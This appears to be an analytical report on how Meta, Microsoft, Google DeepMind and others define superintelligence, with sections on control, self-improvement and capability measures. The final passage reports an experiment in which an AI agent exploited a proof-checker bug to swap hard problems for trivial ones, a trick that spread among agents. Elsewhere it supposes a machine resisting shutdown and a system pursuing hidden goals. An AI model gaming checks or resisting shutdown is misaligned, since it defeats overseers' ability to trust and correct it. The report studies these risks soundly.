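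Meta promoted the new models for law, finance, health and coding, and it has since created a division to sell AI tools to other companies. Zuckerberg had accused his rivals of wanting to automate this kind of paid work. His letter distinguished Meta from them partly by who would direct the AI, and a lawyer who uses Muse does direct it. But Meta's products now look much more like its competitors' than the letter suggested.

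### Could a superintelligence stay a personal assistant?

Bostrom's definition allows this because it doesn't specify whose goals a system pursues. Vinge, though, expected that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. Zuckerberg gave his answer in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026.

He argued that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some values over others. He therefore thought billions of people should have agents that share their own goals, within legal and safety limits, and that those agents would check one another. For example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win in court while being in the wrong, but he expected trials to be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

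The lawyer example works because both sides in a trial gain equally from a better lawyer. Zuckerberg made the same argument about hacking, where defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. He was less sure about biology, where he admitted there was little precedent, and proposed controlling physical materials and developing cures faster. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton objected that Zuckerberg never explained how his framework would handle an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed that concentrated power over AI is frightening. His main complaint was that Zuckerberg had turned safety into a question of who holds the power, when it is unclear whether anyone can control the systems.

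Zuckerberg's argument about control was that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". That is plausible for an agent that books flights, because the traveller can check the booking. The argument gets weaker as the agent gets smarter, for the reason Sutskever and Leike had given at OpenAI. A user who can't judge the work may trust it for bad reasons. At Muse's launch, a Meta vice president said he could not guarantee it would never make a mistake, and ten million people activated it within about six weeks.

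Recursive self-improvement is harder to reconcile with Meta's idea of personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg wrote that an AI engaged in it is "by definition" advancing its own goals, so it is not anyone's personal assistant. He thought that labs would have to allow some self-improvement or fall behind, but wanted people to direct the "significant majority" of the world's machine intelligence. Meta and other companies would achieve this by building enough computing power for both self-improvement and the AI that people direct.

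But people could hold most of the chips and still have a minority of the intelligence. Zuckerberg suggested that a self-improving system might get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same power. If it did so on a tenth of the world's AI chips, it would have about eleven times the effective capacity of all the rest, and even with 1% of the chips it would match the rest. People would keep their majority only if their own agents quickly received the same improvements, and that depends on the labs staying in control of the system that finds them.

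Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them. This limits his own authority, but only over releases, and a self-improving system could become dangerous inside the company before it is released. Researchers at Meta had already been more cautious. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter *Import AI 437* that they had called self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind" and wanted people and AI to improve together instead.

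### Wang's warning

Wang published his essay on X on November 22, 2026, days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude. The essay opened with "Superintelligence is arriving." *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes passages in which Wang argued that the remaining obstacles to models that "greatly surpass humanity in every field" were no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He expected AI to end up "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field. This almost matches Bostrom's definition, since it includes the large margin, the comparison with the best humans and the near-universal scope.

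He argued that AI research takes much less intellect than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models that can prove it will be able to automate AI research and become superhuman at improving themselves. The inference is reasonable for work that resembles mathematics, where a proof can be checked at once. It is weaker for research that depends on slow or expensive experiments, which can hold up a field for years however clever the researchers are. Wang included experimentation in his own list of gaps.

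He was blunter than Zuckerberg about control. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He called it "lazy" to assume that such systems are inevitable and that the only problem is building them safely, and wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

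Nobody knows how to measure whether one mind is 1,000 times smarter than another. But if Wang is right, personal superintelligence has an upper limit. An AI slightly better than people at everything would meet Zuckerberg's definition and might still take instructions. At some larger margin, its owner could not control it, so it would no longer be an assistant. Neither man has said how large that margin is.

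The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that Wang did not say whether Meta's own approach was part of the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave. In a follow-up post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he defended the company by saying that it had delayed Muse by months and that Zuckerberg had called for most computing power to be spent on serving people. Meta did delay Muse, but it used the time to improve the security of a consumer product, a much smaller problem than the one in his essay. Four days after the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained, without naming anyone, about AI bosses who repeat that AI should be "just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender'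 free will to AI* reported the remark alongside Wang's essay.

### One company, two meanings

Wang called Muse a step towards personal superintelligence eleven weeks before he warned about the other kind, machines that surpass everyone, so the two meanings do not belong to rival camps inside Meta. Customers mostly hear about the assistant, which sounds helpful and already exists. Investors and the AI industry hear about machines that surpass everyone, which explains why the company is spending so much and why the rules matter. The division is not strict, since Zuckerberg offered investors both on the same afternoon. A customer who reads Wang's warning could also reasonably wonder whether it applies to the assistant.

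The stronger meaning also helped Meta hire. The venture capital firm Foundation Capital argued in *Narrative power in the AI era* that the label justified Meta's spending and that a superintelligence lab was a far better "rallying cry" for researchers than work on advertising. That argument fits Meta's circumstances. Llama 4 had disappointed, Meta had failed to buy Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, and much of Zuckerberg's founding memo was a list of eleven researchers he had hired from competitors.

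Money probably did more to attract researchers, though. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in the deal that brought in Wang, and *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) puts some researchers' pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Zuckerberg himself told investors that people were joining for the computing power and the chance to reach billions of users. Meta's shares rose by as much as 11% after the July 2025 call, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025), but the company had also beaten its earnings forecasts.

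The adjective "personal" distinguished Meta from competitors that already used "superintelligence". Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that most other labs were building AI for companies and governments, and that Meta was the one focused on individuals. Microsoft had by then chosen its own adjective, "humanist". None of this shows that Zuckerberg is insincere, since he could believe in the goal and also see that it sells. Meta expected to spend more than $130 billion in 2026 on AI chips and other infrastructure, which suggests that the goal is more than a slogan.

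### The four questions

The strong definitions used at Meta cover most of the four questions, while "personal superintelligence" covers hardly any. It is close to a product-value definition because it describes what a system does for its user, but it does not depend on what anyone pays.

| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's letter, 2025 | Nobody | Whatever the user wants to do | None | Help with the user's goals |
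| Zuckerberg to investors, 2025 | Human intelligence, without saying whose | "Every way" | None: "surpasses" | Ability |
| Personal Superintelligence Index, 2026 | Other AI models | The tasks in the index | A few points | Test scores |
| Wang's essay, 2026 | The best humans | Nearly every field | "Vastly"; in the extreme case, "1000x" | Ability |

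## Microsoft: from "humanist superintelligence" to product value

Microsoft created a superintelligence team in November 2025. Its leader, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that superintelligence goes far beyond human performance and that Microsoft would build a limited, "humanist" kind. In April 2026, as the company released a speech-to-text program, he said that superintelligence "is really about" whether models deliver "product value" for businesses. By June 2026 he was again describing machines that dramatically exceed people. Taken as a definition, the April statement would count some ordinary office software as superintelligence and could exclude a machine far more capable than any living person.

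### The November essay

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, and joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI itself and had capped the size of the models it could train. The October 2025 agreement freed the company to compete, and on November 6 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. (MAI stands for Microsoft AI, the division he runs.)

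In the essay that introduced the team, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman defined superintelligence by comparison with AGI. If AGI can match human performance at all tasks, he wrote, superintelligence can go "far beyond that performance". He expected such a system to have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving until it was far beyond people "across all conceivable activities". This is close to Bostrom's definition, with a large margin and an even wider scope, though Suleyman did not say whether he was comparing the machine with typical people or the best ones. He also expected superintelligence to be more valuable than anything people had ever known, but he treated that value as a result of its abilities.

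He then explained why Microsoft was not aiming for that kind of system. No developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain a machine designed to keep getting smarter than them. Because it would keep improving itself, people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part.

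His alternative was humanist superintelligence, which he described as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would be "problem-oriented", meaning that developers would start from a particular problem in society instead of trying to beat all humans at all tasks. They would often specialise in one domain and would have real limits on their autonomy. The next day, Suleyman repeated the argument in a Project Syndicate article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance at all tasks, but named domain-specific superintelligence as his aim.

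Suleyman's main example was medicine. *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case challenges, in which readers try to diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. He wrote that MAI-DxO, a Microsoft program that coordinates AI models, solved 85% of them, while doctors reached about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. He expected "medical superintelligence" within a few years.

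Bostrom would allow that phrase, but he expected a superintelligence in a single field to be vastly better than its best experts. Suleyman promised only "expert level performance" across diagnostics. The reported result exceeds that level by a wide margin, but only in diagnosing published cases, which is one part of a doctor's work. In December Suleyman said that the research was still in peer review and that clinical trials would follow.

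The essay is less consistent about specialisation. Its first example of humanist superintelligence is an AI companion for everyone, which would work across several domains by helping people learn, get things done, share their mental load and talk through ideas. The companion is much the same product as Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence, although Suleyman promised that his would push back when that was in the user's interest.

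"Humanist" describes what a system is for and who controls it, without setting a minimum level of ability. On the team's web page, Suleyman gives its mission as building "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control". A company could achieve that in any year, however capable the systems of the day were. "Humanist" also conflicts with "superintelligence". If nobody yet knows how to control a machine that is smarter than people and still improving, then until someone finds out, no machine can be both humanist and superintelligent in the full sense, and Microsoft can use the name only for something less.

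### "Better than all humans combined"

In December 2025 Bloomberg asked Suleyman what superintelligence meant to him. He replied that in the industry it meant an AI system that could learn any new task and perform "better than all humans combined, at all tasks". He called this "a very high bar" and said it came with a great deal of risk.

The comparison with all humans combined is much stricter than the one in his essay a month earlier, because humanity as a whole can run a space programme and a global food system, which no individual can. Kahn had used a similar standard in 2024, but the industry never agreed on it, since OpenAI's founders and Zuckerberg had both set lower ones.

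Suleyman distanced himself somewhat from the definition by attributing it to the industry. He said he preferred the humanist framing, and that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us" until it could prove the system would remain safe. He agreed with the interviewer that the company would not release a superintelligence until it was confident of controlling it, and he called containment and alignment "red lines". He said that the abilities to set goals, improve one's own code and act autonomously would raise the risk, and he expected them to start appearing within five or perhaps ten years.

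He had not given up on general systems, though. In the same interview, he said the new OpenAI agreement allowed his team to work on methods with the potential "to exceed human performance at all tasks". He had called that kind of system risky a few minutes earlier. Bloomberg's interviewer noted that one industry observer thought the humanist approach might clash with Microsoft's need to justify its spending on AI.

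### April 2026: "delivering product value"

In mid-March 2026 Microsoft combined its business and consumer teams for Copilot, its AI assistant. Another executive, Jacob Andreou, took over the products, freeing Suleyman to work on superintelligence and new models. Suleyman told The Verge that superintelligence was now "purely my focus" and that he had been preparing for the change for up to nine months.

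The Verge published its interview with Suleyman, *Microsoft's new 'superintelligence' game plan is all about business* (Field, 2026), on April 2, the day Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-1. Suleyman said superintelligence "is really about" whether Microsoft's models can deliver "product value for the millions of enterprises that depend on us" for language models. He called this "really our focus" and said the company wanted to deliver for developers, enterprises and many consumers.

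Field wrote that for Suleyman "superintelligence" was "strictly about business and productivity". She noted that the word's meaning was already vague and shifting across the industry, and that AI companies were under growing pressure to bring in revenue. She saw a similar change of strategy at OpenAI.

MAI-Transcribe-1 turns recorded speech into text in 25 languages. Microsoft offered it for transcribing meetings, captioning videos and analysing customer-service calls, and said it could handle background noise, poor recordings and people talking over one another. Ten people built the model, while a larger team found data and managed suppliers. Suleyman said its computing cost was half that of its best competitors, which he called a "huge cost-saving" for Microsoft.

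It seems to be a good product. A post on longform.social mocked the launch with the line "This is the superintelligence. It can hear you in real time," but conceded that the model was technically solid. According to the post, the model got an average of 3.8% of words wrong on a standard multilingual test and beat an OpenAI speech model, Whisper-large-v3, in all 25 languages. At that rate, the transcript of an hour-long meeting, with people speaking 150 words a minute, would contain about 340 errors.

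### Building blocks

Suleyman discussed humanist superintelligence again in June at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers. In his speech, *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), he described it as "state of the art" AI designed to serve "people and organizations, and not to replace them". He announced seven models for images, speech, reasoning and coding, including a new version of the transcription model that covered 43 languages and was being added to Copilot, Teams and GitHub. Microsoft would also build a health model with the American hospital group Mayo Clinic. Of the models in the speech, the health model came closest to the specialised systems he had described in November.

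In an interview at the conference, Suleyman called the seven models "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence" (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO*). He reasoned that a future system would have to see, hear, communicate and reason, and that Microsoft now had a model for each ability. The description is fair in that a superintelligence would probably need abilities such as understanding speech, but having a component tells us little about how close the whole system is. Suleyman added that the test of the technology was whether it sped up human progress, and that people should reject it if it did not. This is also a test of value, but of value to society, and a company could pass it without selling anything.

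Suleyman gave his fullest account of the word "superintelligence" in *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, a June 8 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. He said superintelligence was "just around the corner" and would be "basically the most valuable technology of all time", so Microsoft could not depend on another company for it indefinitely. When the host, Nilay Patel, suggested that Suleyman had said superintelligence was here, Suleyman corrected him.

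At the end, Patel asked for a tight definition. Suleyman said that AGI would be as good as most people at most things, while a superintelligence would match people on all tasks, "dramatically exceed human performance across many of those tasks" and discover new knowledge by itself, like a true scientist. This definition is again about capability, but it is easier to meet than the one he gave Bloomberg, because the machine only has to be far better than individual people, and only at many tasks.

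He also removed self-improvement from the definition. In November he had treated continual self-improvement as part of superintelligence and the main reason that people would have to contain it forever. In June he assigned it to the "singularity", a later stage that he thought was decades away. So the superintelligence he said was around the corner was less alarming than the one in his essay.

His forecast was hard to follow even with the easier definition. He told Patel that human-level performance on most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence", that the field probably needed "a couple more big breakthroughs", and that nobody knew whether language models alone would be enough. He may have expected the breakthroughs soon, but he also said that OpenAI still made the best models in the world, and that Microsoft's new reasoning model was roughly level on benchmarks with Claude Opus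 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

In September Microsoft returned fully to the stronger meaning of "superintelligence". NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* described a 38-page draft of rules for Microsoft's future models. The company rejected a race towards an unrestricted, all-purpose superintelligence that would undermine human control, even if this meant giving up some capability or generality. The rules would require models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft had not yet trained any model on them and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

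Days later Suleyman criticised Anthropic for training its Claude models on speculation about whether they might be conscious. CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* reported that he wrote that controlling something "more capable and more intelligent than all of humanity" was already an immense challenge. He also told Reuters that controlling a superintelligence would be the greatest challenge of the twenty-first century, in an interview carried in Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* (2026). His warning makes no sense if "superintelligence" has its April meaning of models that deliver product value for enterprises, because companies have sold such models for years and nobody thinks controlling them is the greatest challenge of the century.

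### Three systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was the quickest to object. In *The two wildest stories today in tech*, he accused Suleyman of redefining superintelligence from AI smarter than the smartest humans to something "a lot more mundane". By the new standard, he wrote, mobile phones and Microsoft Word would be superintelligent.

Applying the April wording to a transcription model, a word processor and a vastly superhuman machine that nobody sells shows the scope of the objection.

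A transcription model such as MAI-Transcribe-1 easily qualifies as superintelligence if the word means product value. Companies will pay for accurate transcripts, and a cheaper model gives them more for their money. By Bostrom's definition the model is nowhere near a superintelligence because, like a calculator, it does only a narrow task. It may well transcribe faster and in more languages than any person, but it cannot plan the meeting or judge whether the decisions made there were wise. If Microsoft found a way to run the same model for half as much, its product value would rise without any change in its ability.

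Microsoft Word delivers enormous value to millions of enterprises, but Suleyman was talking about "these models", and Word is not an AI model. Neither is a phone, so his words, read literally, exclude both of Marcus's examples. But his words would still include some of the software used with those products. The software that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard is often a language model, as are some of the grammar checkers people use with word processors, and businesses find both useful. If a useful language model is enough, superintelligence arrived years ago. Suleyman also said "world-class", which would rule out a poor grammar checker but not the best one on the market, because the phrase compares models only with competing models.

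The most important case is a vastly superhuman system that nobody sells. Suppose a laboratory trains a machine that far outperforms the best people in nearly every field and keeps it in its own data centre. The machine might design weapons for a government, do AI research, or sit unused because its makers are not sure it would let them turn it off. It would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition as soon as it reached that level of ability, but it would not meet the April wording because it has no customers and so delivers no product value.

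A defender could argue that this machine qualifies because Suleyman asked whether models are "capable of" delivering value, and it could deliver plenty if the laboratory chose to sell it. The reported test in OpenAI's contract also counted the ability to generate profits. On this reading, a safe machine that its owner keeps private would still count as superintelligence, but one that nobody can safely sell would not, because it cannot be a product. Sutskever and Leike's warning at OpenAI was about machines that nobody can safely sell.

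Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would hold back a superintelligence until it was confident of controlling it. If superintelligence means models that deliver product value, that promise applies to no model, because a model that Microsoft holds back delivers no product value.

### What can be said for the April wording

Marcus took the new meaning, together with OpenAI's purchase of a podcast network on the same day, as a sign that with "actual AGI nowhere in sight", the companies had only redefinition and spin left. Later events do not fit this explanation well. Suleyman raised the standard again two months later, which he would have had little reason to do if he had lowered it to cover up a lack of progress. Progress also continued, with Microsoft announcing seven models in June.

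A kinder explanation is that Suleyman was describing his team's priorities rather than defining superintelligence. He followed the remark with "That's really our focus", which sounds like a description of a work plan. He also defined superintelligence by capability in the two months before the new year and again in June and September. This reading is probably right about what he believes.

It is less successful as a defence of how Microsoft uses the word. In his prepared Build speech, Suleyman described what the company calls humanist superintelligence and set no standard of ability beyond the state of the art. The April remark was looser but followed the same pattern. Microsoft's superintelligence team releases transcription and coding models for businesses. If "superintelligence" refers to the team's distant goal, product value is a poor summary of it. If the word refers to the team's daily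 work, Microsoft is giving customers and investors an exaggerated description of ordinary commercial software.

Suleyman's argument for specialised systems is another defence. He wrote in November that a series of domain-specific superintelligences "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a general one. This is true of many narrow systems. A transcription model, for example, cannot form a plan or copy itself to another computer, and a listener can find its mistakes by replaying the recording.

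A specialised system can still be dangerous. A program that only found security flaws, but did so far better than any human expert, would be very dangerous if misused. Microsoft's draft code forbids its models to help with offensive cyberoperations or biological weapons. A machine that was superhuman only at AI research might be enough to begin Good's intelligence explosion. The safety of a narrow system depends on its field and on what it can do without human approval.

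Microsoft also may not keep its systems narrow. Suleyman told Patel that the company's new reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was "general-purpose", and that the aim was for each business to adapt it to its own needs. That is a sensible way to serve millions of enterprises with different needs, but it also means that customer demand pushes the company towards broad systems and agents that can do more by themselves. Suleyman had admitted in the essay that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and he thought that only coordination between companies and governments could solve the problem. The case for narrow systems supports the November plan but not the April wording, which does not mention specialisation. Under that wording, a reckless general agent would count as superintelligence as long as businesses got value from it.

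The last defence is that customers can check value. A company can compare two transcripts with a recording, or see whether its bill has gone down, whereas nobody has a test for whether a system is better than all humans combined. At Build, Microsoft reported that models it had adapted to the consulting firm McKinsey's tasks won more comparisons than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost. Results on a customer's own work are better evidence that a product is useful than a chief executive's feeling that superintelligence is near.

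But value is hard to check, even for ordinary products. Bloomberg noted that when the British government tried Copilot, users reported saving time, but one study found little evidence that this raised productivity. In some cases Copilot created extra work. Patel told Suleyman that Amazon had taken down a leaderboard of AI use because employees were cheating to climb it. He also thought that Uber had cut back after using up its annual AI budget without seeing any value. Suleyman answered that some companies had made mistakes, but that many people told him every day how much AI had improved their work. Neither offered a measurement. Patel was repeating what he had heard, and the people who talk to Microsoft's AI chief every day are not a random sample of its customers.

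Sales also depend on things other than the quality of a model. Suleyman told Patel that 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft can add a new model to programs those customers already use, and a better model from a small start-up might produce far less total value because it reaches fewer customers.

Customers of a real superintelligence would face the supervision problem that Sutskever and Leike described. If the system designed a drug or a tax strategy through reasoning that nobody at the company could follow, the early results might look good even though the system was pursuing something else, and the company could not detect this from a profitable quarter. Customers can judge MAI-Transcribe-1 very well, but their judgement becomes less reliable as systems get closer to superintelligence in the original sense.

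### The four questions

Suleyman's descriptions of superintelligence differ most in the measure he uses. He has judged it by ability, by service to people and by value to customers, sometimes within a few months of one another.

| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's essay, November 2025 | Human performance, without saying whose | "All conceivable activities" | "Far beyond" | Ability |
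| Humanist superintelligence, November 2025 | Nobody in general; doctors in the medical example | Often one domain | None required | Service to people, under human control |
| Bloomberg, December 2025 | All humans combined | All tasks | None: "better" | Ability |
| The Verge, April 2026 | Nobody, or perhaps competing models | Whatever businesses need from language models | None | Product value |
| Decoder, June 2026 | Human performance, without saying whose | All tasks for parity, many for superiority | "Dramatically" | Ability, including the discovery of new knowledge |
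| Suleyman's essay, September 2026 | All of humanity | Not stated | None: "more" | Ability |

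## Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Alibaba: definitions by capability

Some AI companies still define their most ambitious goals by what a system can do. In 2023 Google DeepMind's researchers required a superintelligence to outperform every individual person, and in 2026 they raised the threshold to outperforming organisations of tens of thousands of experts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists the abilities of a comparable system, which he calls "powerful AI". Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence, imagines a mind that can learn any job, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, imagines machines that surpass people in every respect. The best AI systems of December 2026 meet some of these conditions, mainly in mathematics and programming, but not those that require breadth.

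### The 2023 grid

Google DeepMind made its first attempt in November 2023. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and proposed a grid in their place. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

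"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, rates AI systems by performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI". An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person. Competent, expert and virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that is both superhuman and general. The paper rates the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, ChatGPT as general but emerging, and the grammar checker Grammarly as expert and narrow. Office software like Grammarly could pass Mustafa Suleyman's "product value" test at Microsoft, but on this scale it is two levels too weak for ASI and is not general.

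Google DeepMind's paper "Levels of AGI" gives two reasons for not measuring AI by economic value, a possible yardstick it draws from OpenAI's Charter. Some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. A system also has to be in use before it can produce economic value, and law, ethics or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use. The paper therefore judges a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

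One of the nine cases Morris and colleagues considered was a test Suleyman proposed in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, which was to give an AI $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million within a few months. They liked that this was a complex task in the real world, but found it narrower than OpenAI's definition and warned that an AI pursuing only profit could be dangerous. They published this criticism more than two years before Suleyman spoke of "product value".

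The grid's weak point is that generality has only two values. A system that beats everyone at 40% of intellectual tasks and one that beats everyone at two tasks might both count as narrow, although they are very different. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed a graded scale instead, which the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered.

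*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates definitions by how well they could settle a claim that AGI has arrived. It credits Google DeepMind's grid with being explicit about generality and autonomy, but finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, so revision is left to someone's discretion. Google DeepMind also builds some of the systems it would rate.

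### Better than an organisation

In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a much longer report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which it has since revised. The report uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on both papers.

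To make the threshold more concrete, they compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, perhaps ten times faster. Ten thousand experts working for ten years is 100,000 person-years, so the machine would have to outdo that much work in about one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, they could build an ASI themselves and have it solve the problem, and no machine could pass.

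This definition is stricter than Bostrom's, which compares a machine with the best individual minds. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system performing at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their definitions of AGI and ASI. They chose the stricter definition partly to avoid deciding whether a million cooperating copies of one program are an individual or a group.

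They also considered defining ASI as the point at which adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves its results. They rejected this because it might be a much higher standard, and because it encourages the mistaken idea that people would be obsolete, even though someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Behind this threshold is a mathematical theory of intelligence that has no human beings in it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also worked on the 2026 report, started from an informal definition. Intelligence, they wrote, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

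Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a job. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
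- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but people consider 10 the intelligent answer because it follows from a simpler rule.

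Two environments are enough to show how the formula works. In the first, adapted from an example in the paper, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the one before. The possible reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. The second environment is chess. Suppose that the shortest programs for them are 5 and 15 bits long. (Real ones would be much longer, but only the difference affects the comparison.)

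A simple learning program earns nothing for two rounds, then detects the pattern and alternates from the third round on. Its rewards of 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on add up to 1/4. It plays chess very badly. A chess computer like IBM's Deep Blue earns 0.9 at chess and nothing in the other game, which it cannot play.

| | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 1/32 | 0.25 | 0 |
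| Chess | 1/32,768 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.0078 | 0.000027 |

The learner scores almost 300 times as much as a machine that could beat the world chess champion. The gap over all environments has the same cause, since a flexible program can score something in a great many simple environments and a specialist in hardly any. The measure therefore includes the breadth that Bostrom's verbal definition requires.

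Nobody can calculate the full score. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, but some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a random sample of programs, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops an approximation for real agents. Even an approximation depends on the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be longer in another. Changing the language can therefore change how two agents rank.

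Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues call this limit Universal AI and place it at the end of a continuum that runs through AGI and ASI. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach its score. AIXI is optimal only on average, and a specialised program can beat it on a particular set of tasks.

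The theory supports one part of the 2026 definition, that machine intelligence can continue far beyond the human level before it reaches a ceiling, but it does not establish where the human level is. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. The definition's figures of tens of thousands of experts and ten years are the researchers' judgement, which they call informal. They also admit that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of a system's impact on the real world.

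### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time. The first is more scale. They estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the effective computing power available for AI by about 1.5, growing investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. The combined growth is about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective computing power would grow 10-billion-fold in a decade, enough to run 10 billion copies of an AI for every copy that runs today, which is more than the number of people alive. The other routes are a new kind of algorithm, which is almost impossible to forecast, large groups of cooperating AGIs, and recursive self-improvement.

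The group route would produce a version of Bostrom's collective superintelligence, since millions of copies of an ordinary model might outperform a large research institute. The copies could share what they learn faster than any human staff could, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this would work for most problems or only for those that can easily be divided into parts.

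They list seven possible obstacles, and computing power could do a lot to overcome three of them. Developers may run out of good training data, but models can produce more through simulation and practice. Costs may exceed what investors will pay, unless AI earns enough to fund its own expansion. Research gets harder as a field matures. By one estimate, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But if computing power grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about fifteen months. This partly answers the objection that weakened Good's argument, though it applies only to the thinking involved in research, not to the experiments.

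Computing power may not help with the next three problems. First, large neural networks trained on existing data may be the wrong foundation. Second, they may be limited to the concepts in their training data. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could have arrived at general relativity, however much text it had. The third problem is evaluation. Improvement needs a reliable signal of what counts as better, and the limits of human supervision that worried Sutskever and Leike also apply here.

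They illustrate the evaluation problem with an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

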